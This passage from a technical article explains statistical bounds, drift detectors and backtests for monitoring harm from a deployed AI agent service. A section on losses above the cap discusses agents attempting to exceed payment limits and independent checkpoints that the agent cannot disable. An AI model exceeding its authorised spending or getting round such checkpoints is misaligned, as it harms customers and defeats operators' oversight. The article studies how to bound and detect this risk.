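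An upper bound requires information from outside the log. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) avoids the theorem by requiring every value to lie in a known range. *Can we have it all?* (2025) restricts the distribution's moments, which are averages of powers of the data, such as the variance.

### Bounds from a cap on each loss

If no task can cost more than B, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound on average harm equal to the average in the log plus

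B × √(ln 20/(2n)).

The formula assumes that tasks are independent and that their distribution does not change. With the cap on harm per task, B, at $10,000 and 6 million tasks, the margin is $5.00 per task. This is very loose because the formula allows for the worst case within the cap, in which half of all tasks cost nothing and the other half cost $10,000. The operator could get a tighter bound on the average harm by multiplying the upper bound on the failure rate, 21.0 per 100,000, by $10,000, which gives $2.10 per task.

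The empirical Bernstein bound, in a version that Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, also uses how widely the logged losses vary. If s is their standard deviation, counting every task without a failure as a loss of zero, the margin is

s × √(2 ln 40/n) + 7B ln 40/(3(n − 1)).

Suppose 1,199 failures cost $10 each and one cost the full $10,000. The average harm is 0.37 cents per task and s is about $4.08. The first term is 0.45 cents and the second is 1.43 cents. Adding both to the average gives an upper bound of about 2.3 cents per task, compared with $5.00 from Hoeffding's inequality.

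The second term allows for large losses missing from the log. Some allowance is unavoidable, because a loss of B that occurs with probability 3/n per task has a 5% chance of never appearing in the log, yet it adds 3B/n to the average, here half a cent. The term grows in proportion to the cap B, so with a cap of $100 million it alone would be $143 per task, and the operator would learn almost nothing from the bound.

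Either bound can be invalid if failures share a cause. If one fault can affect every task on a given day, the independent observations are the 60 daily averages. Each average can still be as high as $10,000 per task, so Hoeffding's margin becomes $1,580 with n = 60.

### Bounds from a limit on the variance

Some operators can't cap each loss but can justify an upper limit, σ, on the standard deviation of harm per task. Cantelli's inequality then gives a 95% margin of σ√(19/n) above the average harm in a log of n tasks. The margin grows quickly with the confidence level, and at 99.9% it is σ√(999/n). A single enormous loss can distort the plain average, but more robust estimates reduce this problem.

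*ℓ1-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2018) describes one of them, the median-of-means, which divides the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Consider 15 losses in the order in which they occurred:

| Group | Losses ($) | Average ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 12, 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9, 15, 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 11, 970, 9 | 330 |
| 4 | 14, 7, 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 10, 6, 11 | 9 |

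The median of the five averages is $11, while the ordinary mean of all 15 losses is $74.40. If the $970 loss had been $970,000, the ordinary mean would be about $64,700, but the median-of-means would still be $11.

The estimate of $11 is stable but can be far too low. If about one loss in 15 really is that large, the true mean is near $74. The guarantee comes from the margin around the estimate. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of a group of m losses lies more than 2σ/√m from the true mean with a probability of at most one quarter. With five groups, the median can be that far off only if at least three of the group averages are, which has a probability of at most 10.4%. If the operator knows that σ is at most $240, the margin is 2 × 240/√3, or $277. Adding this to the estimate gives an upper limit of $288, which is well above $74.

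With more groups, the chance that half of them are wrong falls exponentially. Using k groups, with k equal to 8 ln(1/α) rounded up, the margin is

2σ√(k/n)

with a confidence of at least 1 − α. The survey by Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, covers this estimator and several others, including one that Olivier Catoni proposed in 2012.

Catoni's estimator counts small deviations almost in full but large ones only by roughly their logarithm. It is the value θ for which the sum of ψ(a(X − θ)) over all the losses X is zero, where ψ(x) is ln(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x and its mirror image for negative x. The operator sets a, which determines where large deviations start to count less, from n, σ and the confidence level. The margin is

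σ × √(2 ln(1/α)/(n − 2 ln(1/α))).

The next table compares the three margins for 6 million independent tasks, assuming that σ is at most $1,000.

| Estimate | Margin at 95% confidence | Margin at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (Cantelli) | $1.78 | $12.90 |
| Median-of-means | $4.00 | $6.11 |
| Catoni | $1.00 | $1.52 |

At 95% confidence, the median-of-means does worse than the ordinary average, and it does better only above about 99.4%. Catoni's margin is the smallest at both levels. For the invented log with the $1 million payment, Catoni's estimate is 15.5 cents, with a 95% upper bound of about $1.15. The payment does not affect the median-of-means estimate, which is 0.2 cents, but the upper bound is about $4.00.

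The margin of the median-of-means depends on σ, which is hard to know, although the estimate itself can be computed without it. *Berry-Esseen Bounds and Moderate Deviations for Catoni-Type Robust Estimation* (2026) notes that Catoni's estimator is awkward to tune when the variance is unknown and is biased for asymmetric data. Losses are nearly always asymmetric. The log can't provide a safe σ. The invented log has a standard deviation of $408, but the unseen $100 million event would raise the true one to about $31,600. An operator who assumes that σ is at most $1,000 is also assuming that a $100 million loss happens less than once in 10 billion tasks, which a log of 6 million tasks can't justify.

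If the variance may be infinite, a weaker assumption can still give a bound. Suppose the average of |X − μ|^p, where μ is the true mean, is at most u for some p between 1 and 2. The same reasoning about groups gives the median-of-means a margin of about

(8u)^(1/p) × (8 ln(1/α)/n)^(1 − 1/p).

*A generalized Catoni's M-estimator under finite α-th moment assumption* (2020) adapts Catoni's method to the same condition, but the estimate converges more slowly. When the tail index ξ is 0.7, p must be below 1/0.7, or 1.43. At p = 1.4, halving the margin takes about 11 times as much data, compared with four times when the variance is finite. If u^(1/p) is $1,000, which is comparable to the σ above, the 95% margin for 6 million tasks is $127. When ξ is 1 or more, as in the cyber-loss estimates, no p above 1 meets the condition.

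### Losses above the cap

A cap on losses gives the tightest of these bounds, but only if the service enforces it. Without enforcement, an analyst can still replace every loss above $10,000 with $10,000 and apply the empirical Bernstein formula, but the result is a valid bound only on capped harm. The $100 million event would then add 0.1 cents to the average instead of $10, leaving out 99.99% of the event's harm.

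The operator needs a separate argument for losses above the cap, and the best one usually rests on a technical limit on what the agent can do. Pan and colleagues recommend sending every tool call and change of state through an independent checkpoint that the agent can't disable or alter. They also suggest monitoring for sequences of actions that look ordinary individually but don't fit the authorised task. For the bound, the limit should cover the total that one task can spend, because an agent limited only on single payments could still make a hundred payments of $10,000.

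The operator can then separately bound the two steps that lead to a large loss, which are an agent's attempt to exceed the $10,000 limit and the checkpoint's failure to stop it. Suppose agents made six such attempts in the 6 million tasks, and the checkpoint stopped them all. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on attempts is about 2 per million tasks, or 72 a year. Suppose the checkpoint also stopped all of 3,000 realistic test attempts, so that it fails at most about once in 1,000. Each bound has 95% confidence, so multiplying them gives at most about one successful attempt in 14 years, with at least 90% confidence. Observing no oversized payments in the 6 million tasks would, on its own, have supported only the bound of 18 a year.

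If the account that agents pay from never holds more than $2 million, successful attempts add at most 0.4 cents per task to the average harm. Adding the 2.3 cents for capped losses gives an upper bound of about 2.7 cents per task. The confidence in this total is at least 85%, because it now combines three bounds.

The argument depends on how closely the 3,000 test attempts resemble what agents and attackers will really try. A second checkpoint may add little if it misses the same cases as the first, as two similar detectors would. *R-BED* uses a bound that holds for any dependence between the two checkpoints' failures. Under this bound, the chance that both fail can be as high as the smaller of their two failure rates, which here is still one in 1,000. Experiments with separately written versions of the same program support this caution. Littlewood and Strigini report that such versions improved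 reliability, but by much less than independent failures would imply.

A payment limit caps only the harm from payments. If an agent sends a customer's file to a stranger, the harm depends on what is in the file and what the stranger does with it. The operator can bound how often this happens, but to bound the average harm, they would also need to limit how much data an agent can reach in one task and justify a maximum for the harm that much data could do.

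## Raising alarms under continuous monitoring

The bounds on the failure rate and the average harm each come from a single calculation on a finished log. An operator of a live service repeats the calculation every day and acts as soon as a result looks bad, so each day adds another chance of a false alarm. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of 60 independent days, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Checking normally distributed counts against the three-standard-deviation limit every day for a year still gives a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, as calculated earlier.

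Recalculating an interval from all the data so far, instead of testing each day separately, delays false alarms but doesn't prevent them. Wang and Ramdas (2022) point out in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* that an interval from Chebyshev's inequality, recalculated indefinitely, is certain to miss the true mean at some point. Errors also accumulate over repeated approvals. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) simulated a system that went through 100 updates, with a 5% chance of error allowed at each new certification. The chance of at least one alarm or failed certificate was 99%.

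The simplest correction divides the 5% among the checks. With 60 daily checks, each gets 0.083%, and the invented service's limit rises only from 35 to about 35.7 failures. But this works only if the operator knows when monitoring will end. For open-ended monitoring, the operator can allow an error of 0.05/(t(t + 1)) at check t, since these amounts never total more than 5%. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) includes this rule in a comparison of monitoring methods for mortgage models. By day 365, the rule allows a false-alarm chance of less than four in 10 million, which puts the limit at about 45 failures. A moderate rise in failures that begins after a year would probably go unnoticed for a long time. Methods that add up evidence from several days detect such rises sooner.

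### Adding up small excesses

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. If x_t is the number of failures on day t, the operator of the invented service could calculate

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − 22.5),

starting from zero, and raise an alarm when S exceeds 24. The 22.5 is halfway between the usual mean of 20 and a mean of 25, the smallest rise the operator is anxious to catch. An ordinary day subtracts 2.5 on average, and the zero in the formula prevents a long quiet period from building up credit against later failures. Suppose four days bring 28, 31, 26 and 35 failures. None of them is above the limit of 35, but S goes from 5.5 to 14, 17.5 and 30, so the fourth day sets off the alarm.

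With a threshold of 24, normally distributed counts cause a false alarm about once every 760 days, close to the 741 days for the three-sigma limit. The table compares how many days each method takes on average to detect a permanent rise that begins when S is zero.

| Mean after the rise | Limit of 35 failures | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 161 days | 36 days |
| 25 | 44 days | 10 days |
| 30 | 6.3 days | 3.9 days |
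| 35 | 2 days | 2.5 days |
| 40 | 1.2 days | 2 days |

CUSUM detects small rises much faster than the fixed limit and large ones slightly slower, so it makes sense to run both. CUSUM also detects slow drift sooner. If the mean rises by 0.1 failures a day, and we ignore daily scatter, S crosses its threshold on day 47, while the fixed limit takes about 60 days to reach an even chance of an alarm.

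The 760-day figure assumes that daily failure counts follow a normal distribution. A single day with more than 46.5 failures sets off the alarm by itself, and under the Pareto distribution with exponent 2.5, such a day occurs about once every 283 days. Positive autocorrelation also makes false alarms more frequent, because high counts tend to fall on neighbouring days and add up.

An operator should therefore set the threshold by trial on data from a stable period. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for CUSUM and four other detectors that monitor dialogues with language models. For each detector, it picks the most sensitive threshold that keeps false alarms on stationary streams below a target, using no data that contain drift. Default thresholds can cause frequent false alarms. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) tested seven common detectors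 with the default settings of a software library. Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, raised a false alarm in 99.6% of the test streams within 2,500 observations.

### Betting against a claim

An e-process gives a guarantee that doesn't require the data to be normally distributed. It measures the evidence against a claim by the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets against the claim at odds that would be fair if it were true.

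Suppose the operator of the invented service calls any day with more than 27 failures a bad day, and claims that the chance of a bad day is never above 10%, whatever happened on earlier days. The gambler starts with $1 and each morning bets a fifth of their wealth that the day will be bad. A winning bet returns ten times the stake. The gambler's wealth is therefore multiplied by 0.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 after a bad day and by 0.8 after any other day. If the chance of a bad day is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain.

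| Day | Bad day? | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | $0.80 |
| 2 | yes | $2.24 |
| 3 | yes | $6.27 |
| 4 | no | $5.02 |
| 5 | yes | $14.05 |
| 6 | no | $11.24 |
| 7 | yes | $31.47 |

The operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $20. If the claim is true, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. This is Ville's inequality. To prove it, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20. Fair or unfavourable bets can't raise the expected wealth above the initial $1. If the chance of ever reaching $20 is p, those cases alone contribute at least 20p dollars to the expected wealth, so p is at most 1/20. Ville's inequality extends Markov's inequality from a single day to the whole future, so the operator can look every day, or every hour, and stop whenever they like. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

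Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use the same construction for any loss z between 0 and 1. To test whether the expected loss stays at or below a level ε, they multiply the wealth at each step by

1 + λ(z − ε),

where λ sets the size of the bet. In the example, ε is 0.1, λ is 2, and z is 1 on a bad day and 0 otherwise. The size of the bet can change from day to day, but the gambler must fix it before seeing the outcome. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* includes a monitor that broke a similar rule by setting its allowance after the outcome. It raised false alarms 15% of the time instead of 5%.

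### What the guarantee leaves out

A false-alarm guarantee does not limit how long a monitor takes to detect a real change. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a valid monitor only by its chance of ever raising a false alarm, so a monitor that never raises an alarm is valid. The paper treats detection speed as a separate aim.

How quickly the gambler's wealth grows depends on the size of the change and on the stake. If half of all days become bad, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.40 a day, and reaching $20 takes about seven days. If the chance of a bad day rises only from 10% to 15%, the logarithm falls by about 0.035 a day. The gambler will then probably lose almost everything in the long run and may never reach $20, even though the claim is false. With a smaller stake the wealth would grow, but even the best fixed stake would take about 245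 days to reach $20. Because the operator doesn't know in advance how large a change will be, GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation of a Python monitoring package, recommends averaging the wealth of many gamblers with different stakes. The average is still a valid e-process, and most of it soon comes from the most successful gambler's wealth.

A long stable period also slows detection. Suppose the invented service has 24 bad days in its first year, fewer than the claim allows, and then half of all days become bad. By then the gambler has lost almost everything and needs about 135 more days to reach $20. Farran's PITMonitor, an e-process for changes in a model's predictions, avoids some of this delay by starting a new gambler at every step. The gambler starting at step t receives 1/(t(t + 1)) of the initial $1, so the gamblers never receive more than $1 in total. With daily steps, the gambler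 who starts on day 366 would need about 37 days to set off the alarm without the others' money.

An operator can detect late changes faster by accepting a weaker guarantee about false alarms. An e-detector gives every new gambler a full $1 and adds up their wealth. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is no longer bounded, but with a threshold of $741, false alarms come at least 741 days apart on average. In the example, the gambler who starts on the day of the change reaches $741 in about 16 days, however long the service had been stable.

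An auditor who reads "5%" in a monitoring report should check which of these two guarantees it refers to, because the same number can appear in both. Xu uses a threshold of 20 to test whether a loan model's scores have become less informative, and the chance that this test ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%. A different rule in the same paper, with the same 5% setting, guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 months. In simulations with no change, this rule raised an alarm on about 6% of paths over 144 months, so it can raise far fewer false alarms than its guarantee allows.

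Betting can also give an estimate of the mean. A separate gambler bets against each possible value, and the values whose gamblers have not yet reached $20 form that day's interval. The series of daily intervals is called a confidence sequence, and with 95% probability all of them contain the true mean. An ordinary 95% interval has this guarantee only for one day chosen in advance, so it can be narrower. After 60 days with a known standard deviation of 5 and tails no fatter than a bell curve, the ordinary interval for the mean is the average ± 1.3 failures, while a standard confidence sequence that Wang and Ramdas quote gives ± 2.2.

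### Correcting automatic labels with a few true ones

An alarm on the failure rate requires judging which tasks failed. Human reviewers are accurate but expensive, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses some human labels to correct the bias of a cheaper automatic grader. Suppose the grader marks 12% of 1,500 tasks as failures. On another 100 tasks, it marks 7% as failures, while people find that 10% failed. The grader therefore underestimates the failure rate by about 3 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 12 + 3 = 15%.

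If the tasks people check are a random sample from the same period, a poor grader makes the corrected estimate noisier but does not bias it. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply both grader terms by a weight, which they reduce when the grader agrees less with people. They calculate the weight only from earlier batches, for the same reason that the gambler has to fix each bet in advance.

The monitor calculates an upper bound on the average loss before deployment once, from calibration data. It uses a confidence sequence to calculate a lower bound on the average loss since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance the operator has chosen. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities, however the distribution changes after deployment.

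In Zhang and colleagues' main test on language models, a small model called Qwen2-VL-2B answered questions from five public benchmarks. At each step, the monitor received one question with a true label and 15 with automatic labels. From step 200 on, they mixed in harder questions, which a larger model had failed to answer. The average loss crossed the permitted level at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and one that used only the true labels did so at about step 530. In a test on increasingly noisy images, the loss crossed the level at step 600, and the two monitors raised alarms at about steps 760 and 800, respectively. A monitor without true labels raised no alarm.

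The quality of the grader mattered at least as much as using one at all. With the weight adjusted as described, the alarm on the question-answering task came at step 509 on average with the weakest grader and at step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest. In a separate run without a harmful change, the false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout.

The reduction in delay was modest, about 12% in the first test. The default settings were also lenient, allowing a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In Zhang and colleagues' approximate formula, the delay is proportional to ln(1/δ), where δ is the error probability of the bound on the loss since deployment. Reducing δ from their 20% to 5% would make the delay 86% longer.

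Increases in rare failures are even harder to detect. If the invented service's failure rate doubled from 0.02% to 0.04%, a gambler with only randomly chosen human checks and the best possible stake would need about 39,000 checks to reach $20, which would take 39 days at 1,000 checks a day. The operator can get by with fewer checks by sampling suspicious tasks more heavily and weighting the results, as in the estimate of missed failures.

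### Three different questions

These monitors test different claims, so one can raise an alarm while another correctly does not. Zhang and colleagues test whether the average loss since deployment has exceeded its earlier level by more than the tolerance. Timans and colleagues test whether the expected loss has exceeded a fixed level at any moment. PITMonitor tests whether the relation between a model's predictions and the outcomes has changed at all.

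PITMonitor needs a model that predicts a whole distribution, such as a forecast of tomorrow's failures with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. If 23 failures occur, that is about the 73rd percentile of the forecast, so the monitor records 0.73. When the forecasts are well calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. PITMonitor ranks each new value among the earlier ones and bets that the ranks are not evenly spread, which would mean the pattern had shifted.

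| Event | Zhang and colleagues | Timans and colleagues | PITMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses were too high before deployment and stay at that level | No alarm expected | Alarm expected | No alarm expected |
| Losses rise after a long stable period | Late alarm | Alarm expected | Alarm possible, but may be late or absent |
| Predictions become better calibrated | No alarm expected | No alarm expected | Alarm possible |

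The delay in the second row can be long even without sampling error, because Zhang and colleagues average over the whole history. If the invented service had a mean of 20 failures for a year and then 30, its average since launch would take 41 days after the increase to exceed 21. GLIDE suggests averaging only the most recent batches to make the monitor more sensitive to new problems.

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of them. Its average detection delay was 77 observations for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that spread through the data in stages. The detector ADWIN did better on every measure, with 0.9% false alarms and delays of 27, 27 and 115. But ADWIN has no guarantee over an unlimited period, and in *What Changed?* (2026) it had an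 18% false alarm rate with default settings and missed 60% of one kind of change. A betting monitor in the same study raised no false alarms but took about 20% longer to detect changes.

Running several monitors raises the chance of a false alarm, which is the same problem that repeated checking causes. If 20 independent monitors each have a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Timans and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds over time for each monitored setting separately, not for all settings together.

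### Labels that arrive late

All these delays assume that the operator learns the outcome immediately. In card fraud, customers may take days or weeks to report a payment they didn't make. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period, and notes that confirming a problem can take six months or more when approval procedures are slow.

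Suppose the invented service's mean rises from 20 to 30 failures a day and every label arrives 30 days late. CUSUM needs about four days of labels from after the rise, so the alarm comes after about 34 days instead of four. By then the service has caused about 340 extra failures instead of 40. No statistical method that uses only the labels can avoid the 30-day delay.

Delays in discovering failures can also hide a rise. Suppose a system averages 20 failures a day, and people discover 60% of them within a week and the rest later. If the average rises to 30, people will discover about 18 of each day's failures within a week, which looks better than the usual 20. The operator should compare the 18 with a limit that is also based on failures discovered within a week, which normally average 12 for each day. This comparison assumes that people still discover failures as quickly as before.

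A betting monitor can settle its bets as labels arrive, but only if the waiting time doesn't depend on the outcome. Suppose customers report failures within days, while the operator counts a task as successful only after a month without complaints. The first labels from any period will then be almost all failures, and the monitor's winnings will grow large even if nothing has changed. The operator can avoid this by settling all of a day's bets together a month later.

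During the blind period, the operator can watch indirect signs, such as the inputs, the model's confidence or disagreement between models. Solozobov tested three kinds of signs on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial drift and blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The combined signs detected every case in which the inputs changed, but none in which only the relation between inputs and fraud changed, as in the earlier example of an airline that changes its refund rules. Fraudsters may create this kind of change by making new frauds look like ordinary payments.

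An operator can get a formal guarantee without labels, but only by making another assumption. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) use a model's uncertainty as a stand-in for its errors. They assume that, after deployment, the rate at which uncertainty wrongly signals an error rises no more than the rate at which it misses real errors. This assumption can fail and cause false alarms if the model becomes less certain about answers that are still correct. The operator needs labels to check it.

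### Losses without a cap

Zhang et al., Timans et al. and Schirmer et al. all assume that losses fall within known limits, usually 0 and 1. A failure indicator always meets this assumption. Monetary losses meet it only if something caps them, such as the payment limit discussed earlier, and the operator can then divide every loss by the cap.

Part of the betting method still works without a cap on losses. Losses can't fall below zero, so a gambler with a small enough stake can never end up with negative wealth, however large a loss is. The operator can therefore raise a valid alarm when the average harm is above a claimed level but, as with a single log, the absence of an alarm doesn't put an upper bound on the average harm.

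Wang and Ramdas construct confidence sequences for the mean of uncapped, fat-tailed data. The basic version assumes that the expected value of the next observation stays constant and that its variance never exceeds a known number, σ². As with a single calculation, no inference about the mean is possible without a bound on the variance or another moment.

Their simplest sequence uses a weighted average of the losses, in which later losses count for less. After t losses, its 95% margin is

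√39 × σ × (1 + the sum of 1/i)/(the sum of 1/√i),

where both sums run from i = 1 to t. For 6 million tasks and a σ of $1,000, the margin is about $21.90 per task, compared with $1.83 for a two-sided Chebyshev interval that the operator calculates only once. If the operator cares most about the result after 60 days, they can give every loss the same weight and tune it for that date. The margin at 6 million tasks then falls to $5.10, and the sequence stays valid at all other times, although it is wider than it needs to be.

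The best of their three methods adapts Catoni's estimator. In their experiments, its intervals were almost as narrow as those of methods that assume thin tails, so allowing for a fat tail widens the intervals only slightly if the variance bound is right. They also extend the method to infinite variance, as does *Catoni-style Confidence Sequences under Infinite Variance* (2022), but the operator must know a bound on some moment of order p above 1. Moments are finite only for orders below 1/ξ, so no such bound exists when ξ is 1 or more, as in the estimates for cyber losses.

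### Alarms that never stop

An anytime-valid monitor can raise alarms constantly if the data break its assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested this on five real data streams, including weather, traffic and electricity use. Three frozen forecasting models made predictions, and a small adapter corrected them as new data arrived. A betting monitor ranked each new forecast error among the previous 250 and made the adapter learn faster when the errors seemed to have changed.

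The monitor assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. On artificial exchangeable data, at most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm. On the real streams, all 135 runs raised alarms, with between 18 and 1,340 in each run. If the real errors had been exchangeable, the 5% guarantee would have limited the expected number of runs with any alarm to about seven.

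Dependence explains much of this. Suppose bad days at the invented service still make up 10% of all days but come in clusters, so that each bad day has a 50% chance of being followed by another. A gambler who bets only on the day after a bad day will win half the time and reach $20 after about seven bets, or roughly 74 days, even though the long-run share of bad days has not changed. The alarm is valid evidence that the days are not independent, but the operator wanted to know whether the service had got worse. In Han and Qu's study, each forecast covered 96 steps and shared 95 of them with the next forecast, so neighbouring errors were bound to be similar.

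The adapter made things worse because the monitor changed the system whose errors it was measuring. Han and Qu ran the complete system on artificial data with no drift, and each of the 60 runs raised between 33 and 42 alarms. They can't tell which part of the loop caused them. They also didn't show that the real streams were stable, so some of the alarms on those streams may reflect real changes.

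Resetting the adapter in response to alarms also did damage. On the weather data, alarms reset it repeatedly during a period of unusual errors. With one forecasting model, the error at the worst step was 12 times as large as without the monitor, and with the other two the adapter broke down in all six runs. Limiting the effect of individual extreme errors worked much better. It needs no statistical guarantee, and it greatly reduced the harm from isolated corrupted data on most of the affected streams.

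Switching to another betting method didn't help. Han and Qu fed the same ranks to two e-detectors, and both raised alarms in all 135 runs. They recommend that anyone who reports an anytime-valid guarantee also report how many alarms the deployed monitor raises on clean data. The operator of the invented service can replay a quiet period through the whole system, including its response to an alarm. If the monitor goes off often, the 5% guarantee doesn't apply, and an automatic response such as restoring an old prompt may be riskier than asking a person to look.

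### Moving the limit after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, corrects the limit instead of raising an alarm. Suppose the operator wants the daily count to exceed its limit on 5% of days. On day t they set the limit so that a share α_t of recent counts lies above it, starting with α_1 = 0.05. They then update the share:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(0.05 − err_t),

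where err_t is 1 if the count exceeded the limit and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. With γ at 0.01, a miss lowers α from 0.05 to 0.0405, which raises the limit. Each day without a miss adds 0.0005, so it takes 19 such days to undo the effect of one miss. Timans and colleagues describe an extension to other bounded losses and point out that its update adds up the same evidence as a sequential test. The difference is that it uses the evidence to adjust the system and never reaches a verdict.

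The method guarantees its long-run error for any sequence of data, whether drifting, dependent or fat-tailed. If α_t falls below zero, the limit becomes infinite, so the next day can't be a miss and α rises again. If α_t goes above 1, every day counts as a miss and α falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T days shows that the average error differs from 5% by exactly (α_1 − α_(T+1))/(γT), so the difference is at most

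(0.95 + γ)/(γT).

With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 days, this is 0.96/10, or 9.6 percentage points. The guarantee therefore allows the limit to fail on between 0% and 14.6% of days over almost three years. Guaranteeing an average within one percentage point would take 9,600 days, or about 26 years.

A larger step tightens the bound but makes the limit erratic. At γ = 0.1, the bound after 1,000 days is about one percentage point, but a single miss lowers α from 0.05 to −0.045. The limit is then infinite or nearly so for the next ten days, and no count can exceed it while it is infinite.

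The guarantee also doesn't apply to any single day. A useless rule that sets an infinite limit on 19 of every 20 days and a limit below zero on the other has an average error rate of exactly 5%. An operator therefore can't be 95% confident in tomorrow's limit just because the method has missed on 5% of past days.

A moving limit has the same weakness as a rolling mean plus k standard deviations: it rises along with a slow increase in failures. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a moving threshold for warnings that a robot was about to fail. When the threshold updated after every attempt, it flagged only 29% of failing attempts by the time they ended. When it updated only after successful attempts, it flagged 94%, but false alarms on successful attempts rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. For the invented service, this suggests updating the limit only with days that a person has reviewed and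 accepted as normal, although the limit then loses its long-run guarantee.

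## Testing a bound against later data and reporting it

In a backtest, the operator counts how often later data exceeded a limit to check whether the limit's actual coverage is consistent with its stated confidence. The operator must not have used that data to set the limit. If the operator of the invented service tries k = 2, 3 and 5 on the test days and keeps the best one, those days become part of the reference period and the backtest needs new ones. The test days should also come after the reference period, because choosing them at random from the whole log would let the operator set the limit with knowledge of conditions that arose later.

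### Counting exceedances

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, introduced the usual test of the number of exceedances. Let x be the number of exceedances in n days, p the stated rate and p̂ the observed rate, x/n. The test statistic is

2 ln [p̂^x (1 − p̂)^(n−x) / (p^x (1 − p)^(n−x))].

The likelihood-ratio statistic measures how much better the observed rate explains the record than the stated rate does. If the stated rate is right and the record is long, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so the operator rejects the stated rate when the statistic is above that value.

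If a limit has a stated rate of 1% and is tested on 250 days of data, it passes with six exceedances, where the statistic is 3.56, and fails with seven, where it is 5.50. The limit also fails with no exceedances, where the statistic is 5.03, because such a record suggests that the limit is higher than it needs to be.

Even a 250-day record is too short for the 3.84 cutoff to be accurate. A limit with a true rate of exactly 1% has no exceedances in 8.1% of such records and seven or more in 1.4%, so the test wrongly rejects it 9.5% of the time. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* (Pajhede, 2015) recommends simulation instead. The operator generates thousands of artificial records in which exceedances occur independently at the stated rate, then counts how often their test statistic is at least as large as the one from the real record.

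Kupiec's test ignores the order of the days. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, criticised checking only the overall rate and developed a test that also detects clustering. It compares the chance of an exceedance the day after another exceedance with the chance after an ordinary day. If exceedances are independent, the two should be equal. Pajhede extends the comparison to any exceedance in the previous k days. The table gives the results of these tests for four exceedances in 250 days, with a stated rate of 1%. A value above 3.84 in any column is a failure.

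| When the four exceedances occur | Kupiec's test | Clustering, next day | Clustering, next seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two weeks apart | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| On four consecutive days | 0.8 | 23.5 | 15.7 |
| On four consecutive Mondays | 0.8 | 0.1 | 9.0 |

The next-day test misses the Monday pattern, which might come from a weekly batch of unusual jobs. The operator should choose k before looking at the results, since trying many values will eventually find a pattern by chance.

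A limit can pass all these tests and still be wrong. *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (Lopez, 1998) simulated 1,000 records of 250 daily investment returns whose spread changed from day to day. One limit was set at the worst 1% of the previous 500 days, so it adjusted slowly when the spread changed. Kupiec's test rejected this limit in only 23% of the records, and a joint test of the rate and next-day clustering rejected it in 33%. The same two tests rejected a limit from a fat-tailed distribution with a constant spread in 31% and 38% of the records.

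Lopez therefore suggests also scoring the size of each exceedance, by adding the square of the excess to the count. This score ranked the 500-day limit below the correct model in 52% of the records, compared with 38% for the count alone. It is less useful for fat-tailed losses, because the squared excess has an infinite mean when the tail index ξ is 1/2 or more, so a single loss can determine the score.

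### What 60 days can prove

The invented service's limit of 35 has a stated exceedance rate of 0.135%. If that rate is right, the expected number of exceedances in 60 days is 0.08, and the chance of seeing none is 92%. Under the earlier Pareto distribution, exceedances are about eight times as frequent, but the chance of seeing none is still 52%. Sixty days without an exceedance would therefore be very weak evidence for the stated rate.

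By the rule of three, 60 days without an exceedance show with 95% confidence only that the exceedance rate is below about 5%. Lowering that bound to 0.135% takes about 2,200 such days, or six years, and few model versions stay in service that long. A single exceedance raises the requirement to about 3,500 days.

An accurate limit would usually fail this test as well. If the true rate is exactly 0.135%, the chance of 2,200 days without an exceedance is only 5%. The operator can expect to confirm the claim only if the true rate is far below 0.135%.

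Refuting the claim takes less time than confirming it. If the stated rate were right, two exceedances in 60 days would have a probability of 0.3%. The service with the Pareto distribution has a 14% chance of producing at least two in 60 days and a 75% chance in 250 days. A year of data could therefore show that the stated confidence is far too high, but confirming 99.9% would take more data than anyone could realistically collect.

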